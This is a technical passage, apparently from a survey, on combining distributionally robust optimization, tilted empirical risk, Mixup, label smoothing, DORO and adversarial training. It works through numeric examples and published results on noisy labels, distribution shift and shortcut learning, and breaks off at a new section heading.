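$$\hat h=\arg\min_h\ \underset{Q\in\,\mathcal U(P_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

The expectation is the average loss of model $h$ if the data follow a distribution $Q$. There are many candidates for $Q$, so $\Phi$ combines their average losses into one number, which training minimizes over $h$. The user makes three choices.

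The combined method starts from a *reference distribution* $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which can be the training sample $P_n$ or an enriched version of it, such as one that spreads each training point over its neighborhood (VRM) or blends pairs of points (Mixup).

The *ambiguity set* contains the distributions that lie within a distance $\varrho$ of the reference:

$$\mathcal U(P_{\mathrm{ref}})=\{Q:\ \Delta(Q,P_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\varrho\}$$

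The distance $\Delta$ determines what can change: the examples themselves under the Wasserstein distance, and only their weights under the KL divergence.

The *disambiguation rule* $\Phi$ is the stance. It takes the worst case in the set, the best case, or neither. If $\varrho=0$, the set contains only the reference, and the rule has nothing to decide. ERM is this case with $P_{\mathrm{ref}}=P_n$. The other methods follow from other choices:

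| Method | Reference distribution | Ambiguity set | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Training sample | Only the reference | None needed |
| Label smoothing | Sample with softened labels | Only the reference | None needed |
| Mixup | Blends of pairs of examples | Only the reference | None needed |
| VRM | A cloud around each example | Only the reference | None needed |
| Label relaxation | Training sample | Up to $\alpha$ of each label's probability moves to other classes | Best case |
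| Wasserstein DRO | Training sample | Distributions within Wasserstein distance $\varrho$ | Worst case |
| Group DRO | Training sample | All mixtures of the groups | Worst case |

The revised version of the paper adds group DRO, which fits because a mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses. A mixture's loss therefore can't exceed that of the worst group.

Label relaxation matches the general objective less exactly than the table suggests. Suppose $\alpha=0.2$ and a model gives the annotated class a probability of 0.9. The loss under label relaxation is zero. If $\ell$ is the usual logarithmic loss, the loss under the general objective is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11, because the label distribution in the set that minimizes the loss is the original hard label. The two match exactly only if the loss is the KL divergence between the label distribution and the prediction. The first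 version's proof omits this difference, although its appendix defines the label loss with the KL divergence.

The methods can also be sorted in more than one way. The table puts label smoothing under the reference distribution, but the training procedure handles it in a later stage for labels, and Mixup changes both inputs and labels. The formula is flexible enough to fit almost any method, so its covering these seven is not evidence that they work well together. It is useful in practice because users can switch to another method, or to a mixture, by changing settings.

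### A separate stance for each part

The ambiguity set can have separate parts for the inputs, labels and sample weights, each with its own distance and size, and a practitioner can choose to be optimistic or pessimistic about each part. For a reward model, they might assume the worst about how users will phrase their prompts and the best about what annotators meant by a doubtful label.

According to Blanchet and colleagues, pessimism suits shifts that occur after training, and optimism suits contamination that occurs before it. The pessimistic objective has a maximisation inside the minimisation over models, while the optimistic objective has a second minimisation there.

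Optimistic methods, which optimise for the best case, are less well justified than pessimistic ones. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that optimising for the best case recovers many estimators from robust statistics, which deals with outliers. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) objects that this is only an indirect justification. The best-case formulation is the opposite of a robust one in the classical sense, and its defenders point to its resemblance to established procedures instead of deriving the protection from first principles. The objection matters in practice because an optimistic method gives less weight to data points that fit badly, whether or not they are contaminated.

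In the revised version, Hanselle and colleagues fix the stance wherever they know when the disturbance arises. They treat changes to test inputs pessimistically. For noisy training labels, they use either label relaxation, which is optimistic, or label smoothing, which is neutral. Timing doesn't determine the stance for sample weights, so they try both the optimistic and pessimistic stances and select one through the search.

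### One mini-batch through four stages

A training program usually processes the data in small groups of examples called mini-batches. For each mini-batch, it computes the average loss and adjusts the model slightly to reduce that loss. The combined procedure inserts as many as four operations before each adjustment.

These operations only approximate the general objective. Hanselle and colleagues argue in the first version of their paper that this is acceptable, because ordinary training also solves the ERM problem only approximately and still generalises well. The comparison is limited, though, because a search that misses the worst case prepares the model for a milder shift than the chosen radius suggests.

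In an invented example, a reward model scores a batch of three pairs of responses. A pair's lead is the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the other. The lead is 2.0 for pair A, 0.5 for pair B and −1.0 for pair C, where the model disagrees with the annotator.

*Stage 1* applies VRM, Mixup or neither to the batch. In this example, VRM adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent each response, which changes the leads to 2.1, 0.4 and −1.1.

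*Stage 2* perturbs the inputs by projected gradient descent, the same search as in adversarial training. Each step is

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_\varrho\big(x^{(k)}\pm\eta\,\nabla_x \ell(h(x^{(k)}),y)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varrho$ enforces the limit $\varrho$. The plus sign raises the loss and is the pessimistic choice. The minus sign lowers it and is the optimistic one. The search starts from the enriched input, so an example can end up further than $\varrho$ from the original data. If the score is a linear function of the input, the worst permitted change lowers every lead by the same amount, say 0.3.

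This stage takes the most computation because each step requires another gradient calculation. In the revised version's experiments with small photographs, one pass through the training data took about 7 seconds with ERM and 25 seconds with three of these steps.

*Stage 3* changes the labels, here by label smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$. Label relaxation at the same strength would give pair A zero loss, because the model already assigns the chosen response a probability of 0.86.

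The paper also defines a pessimistic label loss, which moves probability $\alpha$ to the class that the model considers least likely:

$$L^{\mathrm{pess}}=-(1-\alpha)\log\hat p(y_i)-\alpha\log\min_{y\ne y_i}\hat p(y)$$

Suppose a model gives a photograph labelled "cow" probabilities of 0.70 for cow, 0.25 for camel and 0.05 for horse. The pessimistic loss puts all of $\alpha$ on "horse", whereas label smoothing would spread it evenly. This penalizes the model for giving the least likely label too little probability. A reward model compares two responses, so there is only one alternative to the labelled preference, and the pessimistic loss is equivalent to label smoothing at twice the strength. The revised version doesn't test the pessimistic loss.

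*Stage 4* combines the losses into one number. ERM would give each pair a weight of one third, while an exponential tilt makes the weights depend on the losses:

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead at the start | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| After random noise | 2.1 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| After the input search | 1.8 | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| Loss with a smoothed label | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.48 |
| Weight, pessimistic tilt | 18% | 25% | 57% |
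| Weight, optimistic tilt | 49% | 35% | 16% |

The program then adjusts the model once and moves on to the next batch. Pair C influences this adjustment most under one stance and least under the other, and nothing in the batch shows which stance is right.

### The exponential tilt

The last two rows of the table come from a formula that Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied as a general replacement for the average loss:

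$$\tilde R_t=\frac{1}{t}\log\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\ell_i}\Big]$$

Here $t$ is the tilt, which is 1 in the pessimistic row and −1 in the optimistic row. A positive $t$ gives KL-DRO with $\tau=1/t$, and a negative $t$ gives its optimistic counterpart, so $t$ sets both how strongly the method reweights examples and whether it is pessimistic or optimistic. Each example's weight in the gradient is proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$.

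As $t$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the plain average, which is 0.82 for the three pairs. It gives 0.94 at $t=1$ and about 1.26 at $t=5$. As $t$ grows without limit, the result approaches the largest loss, 1.48, and as $t$ decreases without limit, it approaches the smallest, 0.33. For a class of simple models, Li and colleagues proved that raising $t$ above 0 (a pessimistic tilt) never increases the trained model's largest training loss and never decreases its average training loss.

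With $\tau$ fixed, the size of the ambiguity set isn't fixed. The pessimistic formula equals

$$\max_Q\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_n)\big\}$$

so an adversary can reweight the examples as much as it likes but pays a price of $\tau$ for each unit of divergence. How far it goes depends on how unequal the losses are, and the same $\tau$ can be mild early in training and severe later, or the reverse.

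The formula also works for average group losses if each group is weighted by its share of the data. It then equals the ERM loss at $t=0$ and approaches the worst group's loss, as in Group DRO, as $t$ grows without limit. The revised version puts this range on a scale $s$ from 1 (ERM) to 0 (Group DRO), so a search can also try values in between.

Li and colleagues went a step further and used two tilts at once, one within groups and one between them:

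$$\tilde J=\frac1t\log\Big[\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\,e^{t\tilde R_g}\Big],\qquad \tilde R_g=\frac1u\log\Big[\frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}e^{u\ell_i}\Big]$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. This offers a way out of the dilemma over pair C, provided that someone has recorded the groups. Suppose three photographs of cows on sand have losses of 1, 1 and 4, and the last one is really a mislabelled camel. With $u=-2$, the camel gets about 0.1% of the weight within its group, and the group's loss is 1.2, compared with a plain average of 2. A positive $t$ then raises the weight of the whole group if the model does worse on it than on the others. The experiments in the revised version use a single tilt in each run, over examples or over groups, so the stance has to be the same for all examples.

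### Joint tuning

All four stages have strengths that a user can set: the noise width $\sigma$, the search radius $\varrho$, the label strength $\alpha$ and the tilt $t$ (Mixup has its own). With all of them at zero, the procedure is ERM. If only $\varrho$ is positive, it is W-DRO, and if only $\sigma$ is positive, it is VRM. Choosing a method has become a search for

$$\min_{\sigma,\,\varrho,\,\alpha,\,t}\ V\big(\hat h_{\sigma,\varrho,\alpha,t}\big)$$

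where $\hat h_{\sigma,\varrho,\alpha,t}$ is the model that results from training with those strengths and $V$ is its error, or another measure to be minimised, on validation data. Hanselle and colleagues describe this as a change in the practitioner's role, from selecting a method in advance to specifying a search budget.

The search differs between the two versions of the paper. In the first, an algorithm called TPE proposes settings one at a time, favouring those similar to settings that have worked well so far. The search runs for 50 trials, and each of the single methods in the comparison also gets 50.

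In the revised version, Hanselle and colleagues list all combinations of techniques and try the same number of settings for each. On CIFAR-10-C, four techniques and one label technique can each be on or off, which gives 32 combinations with eight settings each. On the preference data, the label technique can be off, smoothing or relaxation, which gives 48 combinations with 32 settings each. The settings come from a Sobol sequence, a series of points that evenly covers a space with many dimensions. The list includes ERM and each technique on its own by design, but each further technique doubles the number of combinations.

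### Why the search can miss a method it contains

The joint search space contains every specialised method, so an exhaustive search will find a setting with a validation score $V$ at least as good as the best from any one of them. A limited search may miss that setting, and a better validation score doesn't guarantee better performance in deployment.

A limited search has to divide its trials among many combinations of techniques. Suppose W-DRO alone works best, and a random search switches each of five techniques on or off with equal probability. W-DRO then appears alone in one trial out of 32 on average, and about one search in five would never try it alone in 50 trials. A developer who had chosen W-DRO at the start would have used all 50 trials to tune its radius. TPE learns from earlier trials and should do better than random search, but it still needs trials to find out which techniques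 to leave weak.

The range of permitted strengths can also exclude the best one. In the first version, the optimistic tilt had an upper limit of $\tau=5$, and in 15 of 31 settings the search for that method alone chose a value of 4.6 or more. Hanselle and colleagues read this as a preference for the highest permitted temperature. But a larger $\tau$ brings the tilt closer to a plain average, so the best setting may simply have been no tilt at all, which the limit ruled out.

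Sometimes the procedure only approximates the specialised method. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training data has 56 of the 4,795 images, and about a fifth of all batches of 128 contain none of them. In those batches, the tilt shifts weight towards the worst group present, which may be a different one. The usual solver for Group DRO avoids this by keeping a running estimate of each group's weight. Hanselle and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over time or computing the tilt on all the data when groups are rare.

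Stopping weak runs early saves time but can remove the best candidates. In a pilot study for the revised version, with a quarter of the labels wrong, the ranking of settings after 20 passes through the data was nearly the reverse of the ranking after 180, with a rank correlation of −0.8. Techniques that restrain a model tend to perform poorly at first and improve results later. Hanselle and colleagues therefore trained every candidate to the end.

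None of these precautions helps if the validation data don't contain the failure. On the preference data, no technique at any strength lowered the logarithmic loss on ordinary validation data by more than 0.0001 compared with ERM. A perfect search for the lowest loss on such data would return ERM or something nearly equal to it, however useful W-DRO might be after the shift. A larger search space can even do some harm here, because more candidates make it more likely that one has the best validation score by luck.

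### What the user still has to choose

Joint tuning automates one decision, but the user still has to choose the type of model, the loss, the list of techniques, the measure to tune for and the validation data. If the list omits Group DRO, for instance, the tuning can't make use of recorded groups. The choice of measure matters because the setting with the best accuracy may not have the best calibration.

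The ranges of strengths determine much of what the search can find. For CIFAR-10-C, Hanselle and colleagues started with 124 training runs, some with clean labels and some with a quarter of the labels wrong. They kept a strength if it had a measurable effect on the validation loss and wasn't far worse than the best one. The resulting ranges all lie at the weak end of what they had tried. For example, they tested label smoothing at strengths up to 0.5, but the search covered only 0.005 to 0.079. Because the ranges come from data without the shift, they can exclude a strong setting that would help only under a severe shift.

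This rule didn't work on the preference data because no technique improved the validation loss, so they instead accepted any strength that had a measurable effect and raised the loss by no more than 5%. That limit is how much ordinary performance a user is willing to give up for protection whose usefulness can't be measured on ordinary data, and another user could reasonably set it at 1% or 20%.

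A philosophical account of robustness helps explain why such choices don't go away. According to Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, it makes little sense to call a model robust without further detail. Robustness relates a target, the thing that should stay stable, to a modifier, the thing that changes. It holds only within a domain of changes and up to a tolerance. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if

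$$d\big(T,\ T\mid do(M=m)\big)\le\kappa\quad\text{for all } m\in D$$

where $do(M=m)$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$, $D$ is the domain, $d$ measures the change in the target and $\kappa$ is the tolerance. For example, the accuracy of a reward model might fall by at most 3 points when prompts come from any of five new languages. The same model could still fail on longer prompts.

In joint tuning, the measure to tune for corresponds to the target, the techniques correspond to the modifiers, and their strengths define the domain. A combined method covers more modifiers than a specialised one, but someone still has to specify them. Nothing corresponds to the tolerance, because minimising the worst-case loss doesn't guarantee that it will stay below any particular limit.

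Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, also define robustness relative to a chosen kind of perturbation and separate it strictly from accuracy. By their definition, a reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly robust but useless. Hanselle and colleagues' objective doesn't reward this stability for its own sake, because it minimises the loss rather than the change in predictions.

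Tibo and colleagues also show how stability and accuracy on ordinary inputs together give a lower bound on accuracy on perturbed inputs. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on ordinary inputs, a perturbation changes the right answer for 2% of them, and it changes the classifier's answer for 5%. Accuracy on the perturbed inputs is then at least $90-2-5=83\%$. A developer can use this bound to set a tolerance and check it after training, but only for perturbations they can describe well enough to simulate.

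## When do combined techniques help each other, and when do they cancel or conflict?

Searching over combinations is worthwhile only if some produce better models than any single technique. Two techniques may instead have the same effect, or one may cancel the other's. In the revised version of their paper, Hanselle and colleagues prove how several pairs of techniques interact for linear models with squared loss.

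### Exact results for linear models

A linear model predicts $b+\beta^\top x$, where $b$ is the intercept and $\beta$ contains one coefficient per feature. Let $R$ be its average squared error on the training data. In classification, the labels are −1 and 1, and the sign of the prediction gives the predicted class.

Vicinal noise with variance $\gamma$ shifts each prediction by a random amount with mean zero and mean square $\gamma\|\beta\|^2$. Training therefore minimises $R+\gamma\|\beta\|^2$, which is ridge regression. The added term penalises large coefficients and so shrinks them.

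Label smoothing with strength $\alpha$ multiplies every label by $1-\alpha$, and the best intercept and coefficients shrink by the same factor. Each prediction keeps its sign, so label smoothing on its own makes this model less confident without changing its decisions.

Mixup leaves the solution exactly where it was. If two examples have errors $r_i$ and $r_j$, their blend has the error $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)r_j$. Averaged over all blends, the squared error is

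$$(1-2c)\,R+2c\,m^2,\qquad c=\mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)]$$

where $m$ is the average of the errors, with positive and negative ones offsetting each other. Ordinary training already makes $m$ zero by adjusting the intercept, and multiplying $R$ by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum.

Now add vicinal noise to the blended examples. The objective becomes $(1-2c)R+2c\,m^2+\gamma\|\beta\|^2$. The best intercept still makes $m$ zero, and dividing the rest by $1-2c$ gives

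$$R+\frac{\gamma}{1-2c}\|\beta\|^2$$

This is equivalent to using vicinal noise alone at a higher strength. With $\lambda\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, the average of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is 1/6, so $1-2c$ is 2/3 and the noise counts 1.5 times as much. A developer could drop Mixup, raise $\gamma$ by 50% and get the same model. For $\mathrm{Beta}(a,a)$, the factor is $(2a+1)/(a+1)$, which is always below 2.

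The order of the two steps matters, and the combined procedure blends first, then adds noise. If it added noise first, blending would reduce the noise and the errors in the same proportion, and Mixup would have no effect. Mixup also has no effect when combined with label smoothing, because the smoothed labels only define another least-squares problem.

Label smoothing and vicinal noise do produce something new together. Take two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 4, and suppose ERM gives both a coefficient of 1. Ridge regression multiplies the coefficient of a feature with variance $v$ by $v/(v+\gamma)$, so it shrinks the feature that varies less by more:

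| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 4 |
| Coefficient under ERM | 1 | 1 |
| With noise strength 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| With noise strength 1 and labels multiplied by 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Noise strength needed to match the line above without smoothing | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Vicinal noise has the same strength for both features, so that strength can't be both 1.5 and 2.25. Label smoothing alone can't match the combination either, because it would have to shrink both coefficients equally.

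The combined model is the noise-only model multiplied by 0.8, including the intercept, so the two models classify every input identically. Any gain must come from better confidence, which can improve the Brier score and calibration error but not accuracy. Tuning Mixup, vicinal noise and label smoothing together adjusts only two effective settings in this model, the total noise and the shrinkage.

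These results on combinations don't include W-DRO. When used alone with a small radius, W-DRO penalizes large coefficients in proportion to the average size of the errors, so its penalty shrinks as the model fits better, unlike the penalty from vicinal noise.

### Why the results fail for other models

Mixup has no effect in a linear model because blending two points on a straight line gives another point on the same line. Hanselle and colleagues show with two small counterexamples that this is no longer true once there is any curvature.

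In one example, the training data are the points $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the model is $b+wx^2$. ERM fits all three points exactly with $b=0$ and $w=1$. When Mixup blends the two outer points evenly, the result has input 0 and target 1, but the real data point at 0 has target 0. The model has to compromise between these targets, so Mixup changes the solution.

The other counterexample keeps the model linear in its input but uses the logarithmic loss. A quarter of the examples at $x=-1$ and three quarters of those at $x=1$ are positive, and ERM matches both shares with an S-shaped probability curve. When Mixup blends the two inputs, the average target lies on a straight line between the shares. At $x=0.5$ the curve gives 0.634 and the line 0.625, so Mixup flattens the curve. The reward model has both a logarithmic loss and a hidden layer, so none of the exact results applies to it.

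The revised version's CIFAR-10-C experiments, which use a deep network, also depart from the linear theory. Under that theory, adding Mixup to label smoothing should change nothing, but it reduced the calibration error on corrupted images from 0.149 to 0.103, while the variation between repeated runs was at most 0.004. The linear results are a useful warning that two techniques with different names and purposes can have the same effect, but they don't show which techniques do so in a neural network.

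Techniques are most likely to complement each other when the data contain two separate problems. Hanselle and colleagues illustrate this in the first version of their paper with points in two crescents, where one class has a gap in its training data and the test points are shifted. Vicinal noise fills the gap, W-DRO moves points towards the boundary between the classes, and the combination generalises best. They constructed the example to make this point, so it shows only that such cases exist.

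### Rare or mislabelled?

The techniques conflict most clearly in how they weight examples. Suppose a batch has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, and the tilt temperature is $\tau=1$. The pessimistic stance gives the last example about 85% of the weight and the optimistic stance about 2%, compared with 25% under ERM.

The first weight suits a rare example, such as a cow on a beach, and the second suits a mislabelled one, such as a camel labelled "cow". A dataset can easily contain both, and then either weight is wrong for some examples.

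Treating the labels optimistically before weighting the examples pessimistically somewhat reduces the conflict. With two classes, label relaxation at $\alpha=0.2$ lowers the loss of the last example from 3.0 to about 1.9 and the other three to roughly zero. The pessimistic tilt then gives the last example about 69% of the weight. But relaxation lowers the loss of a correctly labelled rare example by just as much, so it doesn't distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled rare ones either.

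In the revised version's search on CIFAR-10-C with clean labels, pessimistic tilts had lower validation loss than optimistic ones in all 16 combinations that included a tilt. On the preference data, three of the five selected configurations with a tilt were optimistic. This fits the idea that optimism works better when labels are doubtful, but five configurations are too few to establish it.

### Dropping the worst-fitting examples

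The reasoning of Blanchet and colleagues implies that when a training set has wrong labels and the model will also face a shift, training needs both optimism and pessimism. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a method is only pessimistic.

They began with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, which has 5,049 training records and four overlapping groups (White, all others, male and female). They trained a small network with ERM and with two pessimistic methods. CVaR training minimises the average loss on the fraction of examples with the highest loss, and $\chi^2$-DRO reweights examples within a limit on $\chi^2$ divergence. Both did worse than ERM even on the worst-off group, the group they should protect, and their accuracy fluctuated widely during training.

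The researchers then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, both pessimistic methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got only slightly worse, but the pessimistic methods got much worse. The label flipping is stronger evidence than the deletions because it shows that wrong labels are enough to cause the trouble, while the deleted records may not have been errors.

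The remedy, DORO, sorts each batch by loss, ignores the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses and applies the pessimistic method to the rest. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same step to another robust method and describes it as an additional "optimistic" layer. In the batch above, $\varepsilon=25\%$ removes the example with a loss of 3.0, and the tilt then gives each of the other three between 30% and 37% of the weight.

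Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, on CelebA (where the task was to recognise blond hair) and on CivilComments. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR training | CVaR with DORO | $\chi^2$-DRO | $\chi^2$-DRO with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

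Adding DORO improved the pessimistic method in all six comparisons. The gain was nearly 6 points for CVaR training on CelebA, but for $\chi^2$-DRO on the same data it was well within the uncertainty. On COMPAS, the pessimistic method did slightly worse than ERM without DORO and slightly better with it.

DORO discards the highest-loss examples in each batch, which works if wrong examples have higher losses than rare ones, but this isn't guaranteed. If a rare but correct example, such as a cow on a beach, has the highest loss, the model learns nothing from it. The fraction discarded, $\varepsilon$, therefore has to be chosen carefully. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at $\varepsilon=0.005$ and fell when $\varepsilon$ became too large. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of that dataset, so discarding the 1% of examples with the highest losses could in principle discard the whole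 group.

Zhai and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ by worst-group accuracy and chose the final model using group-labelled validation data. They tried several ways of choosing a model without group labels and found none of them satisfactory. The method therefore handles two failures at once only if the developer has a good idea of how common each is, whereas the argument for combining methods assumes that developers often don't know this.

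*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that the DORO algorithm has no guarantee of converging and that its filter can fail even at estimating a simple mean from contaminated data. When there is contamination but no shift, DORO's guarantees can also be weaker than those of classical robust methods. If group labels are available, the two tilts of Li and colleagues, optimistic within groups and pessimistic between them, are a more direct solution.

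### Protection against perturbations can increase reliance on shortcuts

A technique that addresses one part of the problem can also make another part worse. Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on features that small changes to the input can disturb, but the features that remain may be spurious, such as the ground in a photograph.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) found that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features, depending on which norm limits the changes to the input. The $\ell_2$ norm measures a change's overall length, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes to each number in the input, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest of those changes. Training with the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm increased reliance on spurious features.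 Training with the $\ell_\infty$ norm did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core features, which are the ones that determine the label.

A simple example makes the condition on scale plausible. Suppose the two classes lie at −1 and 1 on the core feature and at −2 and 2 on the spurious one. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a limit of 0.5 moves every example 0.5 towards the other class on both features, so the classes now lie at −0.5 and 0.5 on the core feature and at −1.5 and 1.5 on the spurious one. The gap between the classes on the spurious feature was twice the gap on the core feature before the attack, and is three times as large afterwards. If the two features had equal scales, the ratio wouldn't change.

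In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) look for conditions under which this trade-off disappears. In their model, the core feature always agrees with the label, and the spurious feature agrees with it in a fraction $\zeta$ of the training data. They also vary how easily a classifier can separate the two classes using each feature. To keep the mathematics manageable, they train one linear classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then test both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

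When the spurious correlation was severe and the spurious feature was easier to learn than the core feature, both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations could lower test accuracy. But $\ell_\infty$ perturbations improved accuracy across a broad range of conditions when the correlation was moderate, and even when it was severe if the core feature was easier to learn. Wang and colleagues found no comparable range of conditions in which $\ell_2$ perturbations helped. Ordinary adversarial training, which generates new perturbations at every step, gave matching results.

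Their experiments use synthetic data with two features and linear classifiers, and they acknowledge that it is hard to measure how separable a feature is in real images, so a developer can't yet look up which case applies. The direction of the effect matters for Hanselle and colleagues' combined procedure because the revised version's W-DRO searches within an $\ell_2$ limit, the type with the less favourable record. Greater reliance on the background would show up on Waterbirds, but the experiment there includes only the group tilt. The revised version does report that W-DRO raised the error on some kinds of image corruption while lowering it on most.

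### Several shortcuts at once

Real data often contain several spurious features, or shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li et al., 2024) lists six kinds that language models pick up from the examples in a prompt, including single words, the position of an answer and the style of the text. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov et al., 2023) reports that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another.

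*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how this happens in a linear model that weights each cue by the logarithm of the odds that it agrees with the label. Suppose the shape of an animal points to the right label in 90% of the training photographs, the ground beneath it in 96%, and a website's logo in the corner in 80%. If the cues are otherwise independent, their weights are 2.2, 3.2 and 1.4. The model is right when the cues pointing to the right animal have more total weight than those pointing to the wrong one.

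To remove a shortcut, a developer can edit the training images so that the cue becomes random, which brings its weight to zero. The table gives the totals for two photographs of cows whose shape is clearly visible:

| Photograph | Nothing removed | Logo removed | Logo and ground removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand, logo typical of cows | 0.4 (right) | −1.0 (wrong) | 2.2 (right) |
| Cow on sand, logo typical of camels | −2.4 (wrong) | −1.0 (wrong) | 2.2 (right) |

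Removing the logo makes the model fail on the first photograph because the logo had been offsetting the misleading ground, even though the model doesn't rely more on the ground in absolute terms. The worst total still rises from −2.4 to −1.0. Alavi proves that, in the linear model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups. The model classifies all such groups correctly once the core cue outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, so not every shortcut has to be removed.

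Alavi tested the prediction on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. The background (land or water) matched the bird in 95% of training images, and the watermark matched in 90%. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with ERM, 85.8% after removing the watermark, 93.4% after removing the background and 98.2% after removing both. But removing only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading, and removing only the background lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. A developer who expects misleading backgrounds and ordinary watermarks would therefore get better accuracy from ERM than from removing only the watermark.

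Protection also didn't extend to shortcuts outside the list. In a task with cats and dogs, Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to the images and removed four of them. Accuracy on groups where only the other four were misleading fell by 42 points on average. A test of the four known shortcuts would have missed this drop. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly criticizes current evaluations for mainly checking whether a model avoids known shortcuts and not whether it uses meaningful features.

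Removing the background and removing the watermark support each other, because a model with both shortcuts removed tolerates more wrong labels. When Alavi pasted the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the edited images and kept the old labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% for the model with only the background removed. The wrong birds made the bird itself a less reliable cue, so the model relied on the watermark instead. Removing both shortcuts eliminated that alternative and raised the share of wrong birds at which performance broke down from about 3% to about 21%. These thresholds agree with the theory after a correction for unequal class sizes, which Alavi added when the original prediction proved too optimistic.

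These experiments support breadth only for shortcuts that somebody can name and edit precisely. Alavi's edits in these experiments were exact because the images were composites of known parts. When a generative model made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy on the bird images reached only 78.9%.

### Effects alone and effects in combination

The first version of the paper by Hanselle and colleagues directly measures how techniques interact. The researchers evaluated the reward model on the harmlessness comparisons under all eight combinations of three techniques (vicinal noise, label smoothing and the pessimistic tilt), with each technique either off or at its tuned strength. They then used a generalisation of the Shapley value to divide the results into each technique's contribution and the interactions between techniques.

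For accuracy and the Brier score, label smoothing contributed least of the three by itself, but its interaction with the pessimistic tilt was the largest effect. A plausible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that smoothing limits how extreme the losses become. Suppose a model trained without smoothing gives its preferred response a probability of 0.999. At $\tau=1$, a pair whose label contradicts that preference counts about 1,000 times as much as a pair whose label agrees. With smoothing of strength 0.1, the model settles at about 0.95 and the ratio falls to about 14, so a few wrong labels can no longer dominate the batch.

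For CVaR, the pessimistic tilt had the largest effect alone and vicinal noise added a benefit of its own, but their interaction was negative. This may reflect a lower limit on CVaR rather than a conflict between the techniques. Whenever a reward model prefers the wrong response, its loss on that pair is at least $\ln 2$ (about 0.693). Every model in this comparison was wrong on far more than 10% of the harmlessness pairs, so none could have a CVaR below 0.693. In the same version's comparison of separately tuned methods, ERM had a CVaR of 0.906, vicinal noise 0.781 and the pessimistic tilt 0.697. Adding the two improvements would give 0.572, which is below the limit. The tilt alone came within about 0.004 of the limit, so adding noise could lower CVaR very little.

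Hanselle and colleagues conclude that a search needs access to the full set of combinations, because the best combination depends on the measure. Their analysis supports this for one dataset and three techniques. It probably understates what some techniques can do alone, since their strengths stayed fixed when the other techniques were switched off.

The revised version contains a similar case on CIFAR-10-C. With label smoothing alone, the error on corrupted images was 25.1%, compared with 24.8% for ERM. W-DRO alone reduced it to 20.8%, and W-DRO with label smoothing reduced it to 18.9%. Each combination used its own best setting out of eight, so part of the last improvement may come from a different search radius. Even so, a developer who tested each technique separately and kept only those that helped would have discarded label smoothing and never tried the pair.

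## What does broad coverage cost when the failure is already known?

A developer who knows which failure is coming doesn't need protection against the others. For that developer, the disadvantage of a combined method is how much worse it handles the known failure than a well-chosen method specialised for it. Many papers instead compare combined and specialised methods on data that contain several failures at once, where the specialised methods are likely to look weak. The best measurements of the gap on a single known failure come from research on adversarial inputs, where researchers have trained some models against one kind of perturbation and others against several.

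### Training against several attacks at once

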